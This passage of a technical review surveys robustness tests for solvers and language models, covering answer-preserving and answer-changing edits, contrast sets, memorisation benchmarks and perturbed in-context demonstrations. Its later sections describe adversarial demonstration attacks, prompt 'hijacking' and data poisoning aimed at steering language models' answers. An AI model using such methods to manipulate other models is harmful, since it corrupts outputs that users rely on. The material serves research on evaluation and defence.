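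Geisler and colleagues avoid this with a loss based on cost, so that any two optimal answers get the same score. For routes, they suggest the optimality gap:

optimality gap = |length of the model's route − length of Y'| / length of Y'

Both routes then have a gap of 0, while a route of length 32 has a gap of 2/30, or 6.7%. The evaluator needs only the new optimal length, not a list of every optimal route. Measured against the old length of 28, even an optimal route would appear to be 7.1% too long.

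An attack can use one loss to guide the search and a different measure to score the result. Geisler and colleagues couldn't easily use the optimality gap to guide their attack on the route solver, because the model produces a probability for each link and a separate step turns these into a route. They searched with a link-by-link loss instead and reported the gap. The search may have spent steps on routes that were different but equally good, though those routes couldn't inflate the reported error.

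### What the 2021 attacks found

Geisler and colleagues attacked models from 2019, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. NeuroSAT, a network that predicts whether a formula is satisfiable, was right on 79% of satisfiable formulas before the attack. The attack could change up to 5% of the literals. It treated each possible literal in each clause as a number between 0 and 1, adjusted those numbers to increase the model's loss, and then converted them back into a formula. One such adjustment, or gradient step, cut accuracy to 26%, while random edits of the same size cut it only to 74%.

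Changing 0.2% of the literals reduced NeuroSAT's recall, the share of satisfiable formulas it correctly classified, to below 50%. Attacks succeeded less often on unsatisfiable formulas, although removing literals still worked in 30% of cases.

Because the edits were sound, these failures can't be due to outdated labels. They also don't seem to be due to the problems becoming harder in general. Two ordinary solvers solved the unsatisfiable formulas faster after the edits. On satisfiable ones, one solver took about as long as before and the other took somewhat longer.

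The same timings weaken the practical case for avoiding a solver in this experiment. On formulas with 50 to 100 variables, both solvers averaged less than 0.2 milliseconds, so Geisler and colleagues could have solved every edited formula with little added time. The rules save more time on larger problems and on routes, where the target can change at every step of a search that may take 500 steps.

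For routes, the attack moved the new cities to increase the model's loss. If a city broke the insertion condition, the program tried up to three corrections and left the city out if they failed. On 20-city problems, adding five cities raised the optimality gap of the route solver, ConvTSP, above 2%. By comparison, a simple hand-written method that repeatedly inserts the farthest remaining city had a gap of 2.3% on unedited problems.

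Geisler and colleagues also trained NeuroSAT further on edited formulas. Its accuracy under attack rose from 50.0% to 54.0%, and its accuracy on unedited test formulas from 89.1% to 89.6%. The gains are small, but accuracy didn't fall, which is what one would expect if robustness and accuracy have no built-in conflict.

### Using a bound when the optimum is unknown

Deriving the new solution from the old one still requires a solution to the original problem. *A General Framework for Evaluating Robustness of Combinatorial Optimization Solvers on Graphs* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2022) removes that requirement by allowing only edits that can't make the best possible answer worse. The evaluator may loosen a constraint or lower some of the costs. An attack succeeds if the solver's answer gets worse after the edit.

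Suppose a solver finds a 10-hour schedule for a set of jobs, and the evaluator then drops the rule that one job must wait for another. The 10-hour schedule is still allowed, so the best schedule takes at most 10 hours. If the solver now returns a 12-hour schedule, the evaluator knows it is at least 2 hours longer than the best one, even without having found the best schedule for either problem.

However, a bound can't detect failures of original-answer retention. If dropping the rule makes a 6-hour schedule possible and the solver still returns the 10-hour one, its answer hasn't become worse, so the test doesn't count the attack as a success.

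Lu and colleagues applied the method to 14 combinations of solvers and problems. Under a fixed time limit, Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, gave answers that were more than 20% worse on some edited problems. *Adversarial Instance Generation and Robust Training for Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) groups this method with Geisler and colleagues' as ways to generate hard problems. However, only one of the two gives an evaluator the new optimum, while the other gives a bound on it.

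### Experts who edit and relabel

No solver or proven rule can determine the sentiment of a film review. Gardner and colleagues argued in 2020 that automatic rules for changing the correct answer usually require a model that can already do the task, so they asked researchers who knew each dataset well, often its creators, to write the edits and the new answers.

The researchers first listed the abilities that the dataset was meant to test, then edited items from its test set to test those abilities. They didn't consult a model while editing, because that would have aimed the edits at one model's weaknesses. An original item and its edited versions form a contrast set, and a model is *consistent* on the set only if it gets every item right.

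Experts have to judge each edit individually, because similar edits can have different effects. One task is to decide which of two events happened first. An example sentence describes an astronaut who followed a normal career once NASA had picked her. Moving the "once" clause to the front leaves the order of events unchanged, but replacing "once" with "before" reverses it.

Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets. For four of them, researchers who hadn't written the edits also took the test. Scores are percentages, and the models date from 2020 or earlier.

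| Dataset | Model, originals | Model, edited | Model, whole set right | People, originals | People, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (sentiment of film reviews) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| PERSPECTRUM (for or against a claim) | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 | 91.5 | 90.3 |
| Quoref (whom or what a text refers to) | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 | 95.2 | 88.4 |
| ROPES (applying a cause to a new situation) | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 | 76.0 | 73.0 |

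The human scores help separate the model's errors from faults in the new answers. On film reviews, people did almost equally well on both versions, so the model's 9.6-point drop probably comes from its own errors. On Quoref, human scores fell by 6.8 points, which suggests some of the model's 15.1-point drop comes from harder questions or doubtful answers.

Consistency can show a fault that the two separate accuracy figures don't. In a test of sentence structure, a parser had to decide which earlier word a phrase such as "with great urgency" belongs to. It was right on 64.7% of the original sentences and 46.0% of the edited ones, but its consistency, the share of pairs in which it got both versions right, was only 17.3%. In 76.1% of pairs it was right on exactly one version (the original in 47.4%, the edited one in 28.7%). There were only two reasonable choices and each edit switched the correct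 one, so the parser probably made the same choice both times in about three quarters of the pairs.

Most edits took one to three minutes each, or 17 to 50 hours per 1,000 edits. Film reviews took longer, with three people spending about 70 hours writing and checking 588 of them, or about seven minutes per review. Each edit for the parser took 10 to 15 minutes. Manual editing is practical for a fixed test set but not for a search. At one minute per label, a search that tried 500 versions of a single text would need more than eight hours of an expert's time.

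### Choosing the new label first

Researchers can also choose the new label first and then edit the text to fit it. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) gave crowd workers a text and a new label, and asked them to edit the text until the label fitted, while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. The label is known in advance, but someone still has to check that the edited text matches it.

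For film reviews, the researchers read every edit and rejected about 2% because the sentiment hadn't changed or the text was spam. They also collected edits for a task in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Three other workers checked each of these pairs, and the researchers settled any disagreements. They discarded about 9% of this data.

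Workers took about five minutes to edit a review and about four to edit a sentence. They received $0.65 per edit and $0.15 per check, so an edit with three checks cost $1.10. Payments to workers for the whole study totaled $10,778.14.

Models trained only on original reviews did worse on the edited ones. With about 1,700 training reviews, the accuracy of a simple word-based classifier (a support vector machine) fell from 80.0% to 51.0%, about the level of guessing. BERT, a language model pretrained on a large body of text, fell only from 87.4% to 82.2%. Every edit reversed the correct label, and there were only two labels, so scoring against the old labels would have counted right answers as wrong and wrong answers as right, giving BERT 17.8% and the word-based classifier 49.0%.

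Training on both versions helped on edited reviews, because words such as "romantic" or "horror" then appeared equally often with either label. The word-based classifier scored 83.7% on originals and 87.3% on edited reviews, compared with 85.1% and 54.3% when trained on the same number of originals alone. However, a separate BERT model could tell edited reviews from originals 77.3% of the time, so the edits evidently left traces in the writing that may also have affected the scores.

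Gardner and colleagues edited reviews from the same collection and used the same BERT setup, so the experts' edits can be roughly compared with the crowd workers' edits. BERT's accuracy fell by 9.6 points on the experts' edits. It fell by 4.9 points on the crowd workers' edits when Kaushik and colleagues trained the model on 19,000 original reviews and no edited ones. The experts' edits were apparently harder for the model, which fits Gardner and colleagues' view that it is hard to explain to crowd workers what a dataset is meant to test.

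*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) points out that workers who rely on simple patterns to make small edits may change only a few of the features that bear on the correct label. A reviewer's opinion can come through in sarcasm or a star rating as well as in adjectives. If every worker replaced "great" with "bad", all the new labels could be correct, but the test would not measure how the model handles sarcasm. Gardner and colleagues accept a similar limit for their own method. Failure on a contrast set reveals a fault in the model, but a model that passes may still fail on edits that nobody wrote.

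## Reasoning tests for language models with kept and changed answers

A reasoning test asks a language model to work out an answer from the text in its prompt. Edits that keep the correct answer show whether the model ignores irrelevant details. Other edits change a detail that the answer depends on, to test whether the model changes its answer accordingly. Reasoning tests also need both kinds because many benchmark questions are public, and a model may have memorised their answers during training.

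A model that has memorised 11 as the answer to the marble problem will still answer correctly after someone rewords the problem or mentions the marbles' weight, but it will fail when a changed number makes 11 wrong. A test can't distinguish recall from reasoning if all its edits leave the answer unchanged, however many edits it includes.

Tests that keep the correct answer fixed can still use many kinds of edits. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) rewords problems, corrupts their text, changes their format, adds irrelevant context or inserts a conflicting instruction. Every edit must preserve the numbers and the correct answer. For most types of edit, a language model also checks that the edited text entails the original, meaning that everything in the original still follows from it. This check alone wouldn't be enough, because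 adding that two marbles rolled away to a problem about counting marbles would pass it and still change the total.

Failures on changed answers are harder to interpret. The model may have recalled the old answer, overlooked the edit or found the new problem more difficult. Measuring how often the model gives the old answer (the original-answer retention rate) helps to separate these explanations.

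### Editing the logic of a problem

*Beyond Surface Forms* (Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi, 2026) applies both kinds of edit to problems from three public logic datasets. In FOLIO, the model decides whether a conclusion follows from a set of statements. In Logical Deduction, it works out the order of objects. AR-LSAT contains puzzles from the American law school admission test.

Each problem had a symbolic version that a solver could read. A program changed one operator in the symbolic version, for example by replacing "or" with "and", removing a "not", or swapping "less than" and "greater than". The solver then computed the correct answer to the edited problem. Finally, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote the affected sentence to match the new formula, using the original sentence as a guide.

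Suppose a red book is to the left of a blue one and a yellow one, and the blue book is to the right of the yellow one. The order is red, yellow, blue. Changing "right" to "left" makes it red, blue, yellow. The answer to "Which book is leftmost?" is still red, but the answer to "Which book is rightmost?" changes from blue to yellow.

The solver's answer is guaranteed correct only for the symbolic problem, so the target could still be wrong for the text if there is a translation error. Three annotators checked 90 rewritten sentences and accepted 89 by majority vote. For the rejected sentence, the original symbolic version had already misrepresented the text. Thatikonda and colleagues also found and corrected six wrong answers among 224 AR-LSAT problems, so some targets were wrong before anyone edited the inputs.

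In the first experiment, the program went through each problem sentence by sentence and accepted an edit only if the answer stayed the same. Later edits built on earlier ones. These are strict label-preserving perturbations, but they don't preserve meaning. A model can therefore get an edited problem right by reciting the original answer, without the new reasoning otherwise needed to reach it.

### Steady averages and unsteady answers

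Average accuracy barely changed. Gemma3-27B, the largest of the seven open models in the main experiments, answered 81.2% of FOLIO problems correctly before the edits and 82.1% after either one or two edits.

One reason is how Thatikonda and colleagues calculated the average. Only 68 of the 117 FOLIO problems allowed one edit, and only 26 allowed two. For the rest, they reused the model's answer to the unedited problem. After two edits, 78% of the answers in the average were therefore reused and couldn't have changed.

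The other reason is that gains and losses cancelled out. The flip rate is the share of edited problems on which a model goes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. For Gemma3-27B it was 16.2% after one edit, or 11 of the 68 problems. The number of correct answers rose from 95 to 96, so six answers must have changed from wrong to right and five from right to wrong.

A high flip rate doesn't by itself show that a model responded to the edit. If a model is right with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its flip rate between two attempts at the same question is 2p(1 − p). Gemma3-1B was right on 47% of FOLIO problems, so chance alone would give a flip rate of about 50%. Its rate after one edit was 41.2%. When Thatikonda and colleagues drew 32 samples per question instead of one, accuracy stayed low at 41% but the flip rate fell to 2.9%, so much of the original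 flipping was probably random variation.

They allowed for some variation by treating changes as meaningful only if they affected more than 5% of the problems. Asking each unedited question twice would give a better baseline, because it would show how often each model's answers change without any edit.

Stronger models flipped less often on the easier problems. Gemini 2.5 Flash flipped on 0.8% of Logical Deduction problems after one edit and on none after two or three. On AR-LSAT, its flip rate rose from 11.2% after one edit to 23.1% after three, though the last figure is based on only 26 problems, of which it flipped on six.

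### Single edits that change the answer

The second experiment made one edit at a time to each problem, and the solver sorted the edited problems by whether the correct answer stayed the same or changed. AR-LSAT produced too few changed answers to analyse. The table gives the change in accuracy from the unedited problems, in percentage points, and the share of problems whose correct answer changed on which the model gave the old answer.

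| Model | FOLIO, answer kept | FOLIO, answer changed | FOLIO, old answer given | Deduction, answer kept | Deduction, answer changed | Deduction, old answer given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-1B | −5.6 | −27.3 | 36% | −4.0 | +2.9 | 24% |
| Gemma3-4B | +2.4 | −29.3 | 30% | −2.9 | −0.3 | 13% |
| Gemma3-12B | +5.9 | −16.0 | 29% | +3.4 | −7.7 | 17% |
| Gemma3-27B | +3.6 | −23.3 | 28% | +2.8 | −13.0 | 13% |
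| Llama3-8B | +5.3 | −21.3 | 42% | −4.1 | −8.7 | 16% |
| Phi-4-mini | −0.5 | −4.7 | 23% | +3.1 | −8.2 | 19% |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.1 | −22.7 | 16% | −0.7 | −0.3 | 3% |

On FOLIO, every model lost accuracy when the answer changed, and most lost almost none when it stayed the same. Memorisation would produce this pattern. The pattern also rules out the explanation that the rewritten sentences were harder to read, because the same procedure wrote them for both kinds of edit. However, the samples are small, and the FOLIO results for changed answers come from 69 edits to 50 problems.

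The retention figures are less convincing because a model can give the old answer by chance. FOLIO has three possible answers (true, false and uncertain). After a label-updating edit, two of these are wrong, including the original. A model that chose its wrong answers at random would therefore give the original answer in half of its errors. With m possible answers, the fraction would be 1/(m − 1).

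Dividing each FOLIO retention rate by the model's error rate gives the share of errors that repeated the old answer. This share ranges from about 49% for Gemma3-1B to 69% for Gemma3-12B, and is within four points of 50% for three of the seven models. Thatikonda and colleagues tested whether retention exceeded 10% of all edited problems. But Gemma3-27B was wrong on about 43% of them, so its retention rate would be about 22% by chance if its errors were split evenly between the two wrong labels, compared with the observed 28%.

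Logical Deduction gives a somewhat clearer sign that models repeat the old answer more often than chance. Its questions have three, five or seven options, so if a model chose among the wrong options at random, the old answer would make up between 17% and 50% of its errors. It made up about 62% of the errors for Gemma3-12B and about 51% for Gemma3-27B.

A model can retain the old answer at a rate above chance without having memorised it. The edited problem differs from the original by one operator, so a model that had never seen the benchmark would also give the old answer if it overlooked the changed word. Retention shows that the model didn't follow the edit, but distinguishing recall from misreading requires a comparison with problems the model can't have memorised.

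### Real and invented documents

In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) tested a different kind of memory, knowledge of real-world facts. They wrote 12 questions for each of 100 documents, mostly introductions to Wikipedia articles on famous subjects. They then made ten fictitious versions of every document by replacing the people, places, organisations, dates and numbers. This gave 1,200 factual questions and 12,000 fictitious ones.

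Replacement numbers had to add up wherever the originals did, as in a text that lists 14 casualties, 9 injured and 5 dead. Events had to stay in the same order, and each new value had to fall in a range around the old one, which ruled out implausible values such as an age of 800. A solver found numbers that satisfied these rules, and web searches were used to check that the invented names didn't belong to anyone or anything real.

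As with the word-problem templates, a stored formula gave the answer for every version. In one fictitious document, a country is liberated in 1938 and its council forms in 1949, so the number of years between the two events is 1949 − 1938 = 11. An AI agent drafted the annotations and questions, but human annotators had to correct almost half of the question-answer pairs, and the work took about 200 hours.

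The questions fall into three classes. The answer to a *variant* question changes with the replacements, the answer to an *invariant* question stays the same, and a *refusal* question asks for information that isn't in the document. The table shows how much accuracy changed between the factual and fictitious versions, in percentage points, across nine models. Reasoning questions require arithmetic, work with dates or another inference, while the others only require finding a stated fact.

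| Answer class | Reasoning questions | Finding a stated fact |
|---|---|---|
| Variant | −8.1 to −6.5 | −9.3 to −1.9 |
| Invariant | −6.0 to +1.5 | −3.3 to 0.0 |
| Refusal | −5.5 to +4.2 | −2.4 to +2.9 |

All nine models did significantly worse on reasoning questions with variant answers, but only three did significantly worse on those with invariant answers. The documents were equally unfamiliar in both cases, so unfamiliar text probably doesn't explain most of the loss. Reasoning doesn't seem to be the main cause either, since the loss on variant answers averaged 7.2 points for reasoning questions and 5.5 points when the model only had to find a fact. One possible cause is that variant answers often require the model to reproduce an invented name, which invariant answers never do.

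Yet the models rarely gave the old factual answer, which made up only 1.0% to 3.2% of their errors on fictitious reasoning questions with variant answers. Unfamiliar names might have kept the models from recalling it, so Tighidet and colleagues also tested four models with the real names kept and only the numbers and dates changed. The rates, averaged by question, were still 2.0% to 3.2%.

A model can lose accuracy on invented documents without giving the old answers. Knowledge of the real facts may help it catch a mistake when it reads the real document. With an invented document it has no such facts to check against, so the same mistake goes uncorrected and produces an ordinary wrong answer. The study doesn't test this explanation directly, but if it is right, a model can benefit from memory and still have a low rate of old answers.

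Replacing only some of the names and numbers tests how a model handles conflicts between facts it learned in training and those in the document. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate of the nine models, correctly answered 95.7% of all the factual questions and 92.3% of the fully fictitious ones. Its accuracy was lowest, at 91.9%, when 80% of the details were new. Six of the seven models in this test scored lower on some mixed documents than on completely invented ones, by less than one percentage point.

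### Putting the old-answer rates on one scale

Old answers seem common in one study and rare in the other, partly because the two studies use different denominators. Thatikonda and colleagues report old answers as a share of all changed items, s in the earlier notation. Tighidet and colleagues report them as a share of errors, s/(1 − a), where a is the model's accuracy on the changed items. The table converts some of their results, along with one from *MATH-Perturb*, a mathematics benchmark.

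| Test and model | New answer (a) | Old answer, share of all changed items (s) | Old answer, share of errors | Share of errors expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO, Gemma3-27B | 57% | 28% | about 64% | 50% |
| Logical Deduction, Gemma3-27B | 74% | 13% | about 51% | 17% to 50% |
| MemoReason, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89% | about 0.2% | 2% | low |
| MATH-Perturb, hard edits, o1-mini | 78% | 3% | 15% | low |

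The gap is wider when both rates are measured on the same scale. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the old answer on about 0.2% of the 3,000 fictitious reasoning questions with variant answers, while Gemma3-27B gave it on 28% of the FOLIO edits.

The number of possible answers explains much of the rest. A wrong answer on FOLIO has an even chance of being the old answer, while a wrong date or name could be almost anything. The edits also differ, since a model that overlooks one word on FOLIO will get the old answer from the prompt alone. A fully fictitious document no longer contains the old facts, so the model can give the old answer only by recalling it or by coincidence.

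The *MemoReason* result is therefore the better evidence about recall, and it suggests that models seldom replace reasoning with a remembered fact. It doesn't settle whether they memorise benchmark answers, because the models couldn't have seen its new questions in training.

### Changed answers and harder problems

An edit that changes the answer may also make the problem harder. Thatikonda and colleagues note that reaching a new answer often takes substantially different reasoning, which could explain the loss of accuracy they found on FOLIO. Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell by 23 points, but it gave the old answer on only 16% of the edited problems, and they attribute its loss to difficulty rather than to retaining the old answer.

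Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) deliberately varied difficulty in *MATH-Perturb*. Twelve doctoral students edited 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of American competition problems. They made two versions of each problem, each with small edits and a new answer. The original method still works on the simple version but not on the hard one, which needs more advanced skills.

| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
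|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |

Both the simple and the hard edits change the answer, so a model that only recited answers would fail both versions. The two strongest models lost almost no accuracy on the simple edits, and o1-mini never gave the original answer there. The changed answer alone therefore can't explain the two strongest models' losses on the hard edits. But those edits also make the problems more difficult by design, and the accuracy figures can't separate the effect of difficulty from that of using a remembered method where it no longer works.

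Huang and colleagues read the models' solutions to find errors that came from treating a changed problem as the original. In one original problem, three people are chosen at random from ten seated at a round table, and the task is to find the probability that the three are in consecutive seats. The answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three speak in a set order, and the second speaker must sit next to both the first and the third. The answer is now 1/36, because the person in the middle seat speaks second in only a third of the possible orders. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right in half of 20 attempts. In 30% of its wrong attempts, it reduced the new condition to the old one and answered 1/12.

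Counting only repeats of the original answer would miss some failures of this type. Another original problem asks for all integers that satisfy an equation. The hard version changes the equation and asks for the smallest solution, which is 10. In 5 of 20 attempts, o1-mini solved the new equation but gave both solutions, 10 and 13, as the original problem would have required. Huang and colleagues inspected 20 errors by each model and attributed 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorisation. These are rough estimates because the samples are small and the researchers had to judge why each solution went wrong.

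One way to control for difficulty is to keep the solution method fixed, as *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) does with templates for school arithmetic problems. Replacing a name in a template leaves the answer unchanged, but replacing a number usually changes it, so the same template can produce both kinds of test. Difficulty can still vary if the new numbers make the arithmetic harder. *MemoReason* restricts values to ranges meant to keep its documents realistic, which also limits this problem.

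A stronger control compares problems that a model has probably seen with problems it probably hasn't, since the same kind of edit should make both groups harder by a similar amount. *MATH-Perturb* allows this comparison because 164 of its problems come from MATH's training set and 115 from MATH's test set. After simple edits, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 45.1% to 35.4% on the training problems but rose from 24.4% to 26.1% on the test problems. The accuracy of MetaMath-13B, a mathematics model, fell from 32.3% to 7.3% on the training problems and rose from 5.2% to 7.8% on the test problems.

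Harder arithmetic can't easily explain a drop that appears only on the training problems, so memorisation is the likely cause for these two models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet didn't show this pattern, losing 5.5 points on the training problems and 7.0 on the test problems.

### Making the new problem easier

Another control makes the new problem easier than the old one, which reverses the confound. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) contains 149 variants of 25 well-known puzzles, all with new answers and many of them trivial. For example, one classic puzzle is to measure out 4 litres by pouring water between jugs. In a variant, one jug already contains 4 litres, so the correct number of pours is zero.

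The best models were almost always right on the original puzzles. On the variants, OpenAI's o3 was right 59.7% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4% and GPT-4o 29.5%. When a variant is trivial, difficulty is a poor explanation for failure. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues attribute most of the errors on the variants to stock solutions that no longer fit and to needlessly elaborate reasoning.

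However, these target answers are less reliable than those computed by a solver. A classic puzzle puts three ants on the corners of a triangle and asks how likely they are to collide if each picks a direction at random. The answer is 3/4. In the variant, the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", and the target is 0. One model explicitly interpreted this as a garbled version of the original and answered 3/4. It may have recalled the original answer, or it may have made a reasonable attempt to interpret an odd sentence.

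In another puzzle, a dog crosses a river without getting its fur wet on a hot, rainy day. The correct answer is that the dog is bald, and the scoring rules reject other explanations, even plausible ones. Some of the models' errors may therefore come from disputable target answers. An evaluator could check this by giving the variants to people who don't know the originals and comparing their answers, much as was done for contrast sets.

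### One changed number and one new wording

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, tested whether models had memorised school arithmetic problems in 11 languages. They selected problems that a model could solve in at least one of ten attempts without writing out any reasoning, then edited them in two ways. Paraphrase rewords a problem and keeps its answer, while NumEdit changes a single number so that the old answer should be wrong.

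After NumEdit, the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, still produced the old answer for 32% of the English problems when it had to answer immediately and for 20% when it could write out its reasoning. After Paraphrase, it solved 81% without written reasoning and 99% with it. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised some answers but mostly work out new ones.

The true retention rate is lower than these figures suggest. About 10% of the NumEdit problems had the same correct answer as before, so a model could match the old answer by solving the problem correctly. If the model solved all of those, they would account for about half of the 20%. Ten attempts per problem also give the model more chances to produce the old answer by chance.

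The Paraphrase result has a similar weakness. The test includes only problems that the model had already solved at least once, sometimes perhaps by luck, so the model might score below 100% on a second run even with the original wording. The drop to 81% may therefore not be entirely due to the paraphrasing. Running the original wording again would show how much of the drop the paraphrasing caused.

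### How stronger models compare

More written reasoning helps when the answer changes, but it doesn't remove every effect of familiarity. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, the reasoning model o3 solved 48 variants that GPT-4o missed, while GPT-4o solved three that o3 missed. In *MemoReason*, the gap between accuracy on factual and fictitious material for the smaller of OpenAI's two open models was 3.1 points when it used little reasoning and 4.4 points when it used a lot.

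A small drop in accuracy can also be a large relative increase in errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost only 3.4 points on the fictitious documents, but its error rate rose by a factor of 1.78, from 4.3% to 7.7%. That was the largest relative increase among the nine models, even though Sonnet remained the most accurate. Llama-3.1-8B lost only 1.4 points but got more than a fifth of the questions wrong in each version.

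Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in February 2026, is the strongest model tested in these studies. Most of the other results come from small open models or from systems released in 2024 and 2025, so they are better evidence of how the tests work than of how the leading models of late 2026 perform.

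## Perturbed demonstrations in a prompt

The tests described so far involve editing the question the model has to answer. An evaluator can instead edit the demonstrations, which are the solved examples that come before the question in the prompt. A language model can learn a task from these examples without any change to its weights, an ability called in-context learning.

A wrong target does more harm in a demonstration than in a test question because the demonstration's target is part of the model's input. In a test question, an outdated target distorts only the score. If someone changes "can" to "can't" in the film sentence and leaves the label as positive, the prompt contains a false example of the task. The false label is itself an attack, even if unintended, so if accuracy falls, the cause could be the new wording or the label.

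### Changing only the labels

The simplest way to study false labels is to leave the demonstration inputs unedited. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested six language models, each used in two ways, with 16 demonstrations with randomly drawn labels. Scores usually fell by 0 to 5 percentage points compared with correct labels. Replacing the demonstration sentences with unrelated text, while keeping the same list of labels and format, lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in three of the four set-ups tested. The choice of sentences can therefore matter more than the accuracy of the labels.

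Random labels are a mild test, because with two classes about half of them are still correct. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues flipped every label instead. The average accuracy of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, while the accuracy of small models hardly changed. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) also found that flipped labels usually made models perform significantly worse.

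Some newer small models do react to flipped labels. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025), Llama-3.1-8B classified 92.5% of film-review sentences correctly after eight correct demonstrations and 47.4% after eight demonstrations with flipped labels.

Whether text-davinci-002's 22.5% is a poor result depends on which labels count as correct. Wei and colleagues didn't flip the test labels, so a model that followed the demonstrations perfectly would have scored 0%. Scored by the flipped rule, text-davinci-002 would have been right about 77.5% of the time. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) flips the test targets in one experiment to find out whether models can learn a new rule from the prompt. The same flipped demonstrations have corrupted labels if the task is still ordinary sentiment classification, but they are correct examples if the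 task is to give the opposite sentiment.

Renaming the labels is different from flipping them. In *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning*, Tao, Chen and Liu (2024) replaced "true" and "false" with pairs such as "cat" and "dog". They copied a model's internal activity from a run with the old words into a run with the new ones. When they did this at certain layers, the model produced the first run's answer in the second run's words. This suggests that the model computes the answer before converting it into a label word, so new label words need not disrupt the reasoning.

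### Editing the inputs under old labels

Attacks on demonstrations often edit the inputs and keep the original labels. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models*, made small changes to characters and words in the demonstrations but not in the test question. With eight demonstrations, LLaMA-7B's accuracy on a sentiment task fell from 92.2% to 40.2%.

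As a safeguard, each edited demonstration had to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its original, but most negations would pass that test. Human annotators then checked the text for coherence, grammar and fluency, but not whether the label was still correct. Many of the edits were probably no worse than typos, but the experiment can't show how much of the loss came from labels that had become false.

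In *BAM-ICL*, a 2025 conference paper, Chu, Zhao and colleagues likewise pair edited inputs with their original labels "to preserve stealth". They call this kind of attack hijacking because its purpose is to steer the model's answers to later questions. They also describe earlier work that alters the labels in the prompt directly. If an edit makes the original label wrong, a hijacker has no reason to care, but a researcher who wants to know why the model failed has to separate the effect of the wrong label from that of the edited input.

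Perturbing demonstrations in a prompt is similar to clean-label data poisoning, in which an attacker edits training inputs without controlling their labels. *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies poisoning to prompts, using text edits chosen for their effect on a model's internal states. Labels kept from the original inputs can be wrong here too, but poisoning could in principle work even when every label is correct, in which case checking the labels would not detect it.

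The effect of a perturbed demonstration is easier to measure than that of a poisoned training example. A poisoned training example changes the model's weights, so measuring its effect exactly means retraining the model without it. A demonstration has no effect beyond its prompt, so an evaluator can delete it and ask the question again.

### Sentiment demonstrations with recomputed labels

Qiu and colleagues removed the false labels from the experiment. Each prompt contained 32 demonstrations of the two-class sentiment task, with an instruction to output only "positive" or "negative". They replaced a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the demonstrations with versions whose sentiment they had reversed, and updated the labels to match. They did not change the test sentences.

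They repeated each condition with 100 random selections of demonstrations, but the test set was small. Every score without demonstrations is a multiple of 1/110, which suggests that the test set had 110 sentences.

They also ran two comparisons. In one, they replaced the demonstration sentences with neutral statements such as "The sun rises in the east." In the other, they kept the edited demonstrations and tested the models on sentences edited in the same way. The table gives accuracy in percent for eight of the 15 models.

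| Model | Original test: no demonstrations | Original test: clean | Original test: all edited | Original test: all neutral | Edited test: no demonstrations | Edited test: clean | Edited test: all edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 96.4 | 100.0 | 56.9 | 85.6 | 93.6 | 48.0 | 88.7 |
| Llama-2-70B | 97.3 | 100.0 | 87.6 | 99.0 | 79.1 | 45.3 | 74.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2 | 98.9 | 66.0 | 95.1 | 93.6 | 62.6 | 85.6 |
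| Llama-3.1-70B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 81.8 | 80.8 | 95.8 |
| Gemma-4-2B | 100.0 | 99.8 | 83.2 | 100.0 | 52.7 | 46.1 | 28.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 97.3 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 99.1 | 100.0 | 92.1 | 99.5 | 58.2 | 39.2 | 15.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.4 | 100.0 | 91.8 | 96.7 | 99.8 |

On the original test, Llama-2-7B fell from 100.0% to 56.9% and Llama-3.1-8B from 98.9% to 66.0%. (The paper's main text gives 96.4% and 98.2% as the starting scores, but those are the scores without demonstrations.) The largest recent models hardly changed. Size doesn't fully explain the differences, since Llama-2-70B lost 12.4 points and Llama-2-13B only 2.7.

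Much of the damage came when the last clean demonstrations disappeared. With 24 of the 32 edited, Llama-3.1-8B still scored 90.9%.

The neutral sentences hurt most models much less than the edited ones did, so the losses don't come simply from having fewer usable examples. Llama-2-7B is a partial exception, because it lost 14.4 points with neutral sentences, a third of its loss with edited ones. The control is also flawed, because a statement about the sun is neither positive nor negative and either label would be arbitrary. The neutral demonstrations are therefore not task-preserving, and they can't show how a model would react to equally unusual but correct examples.

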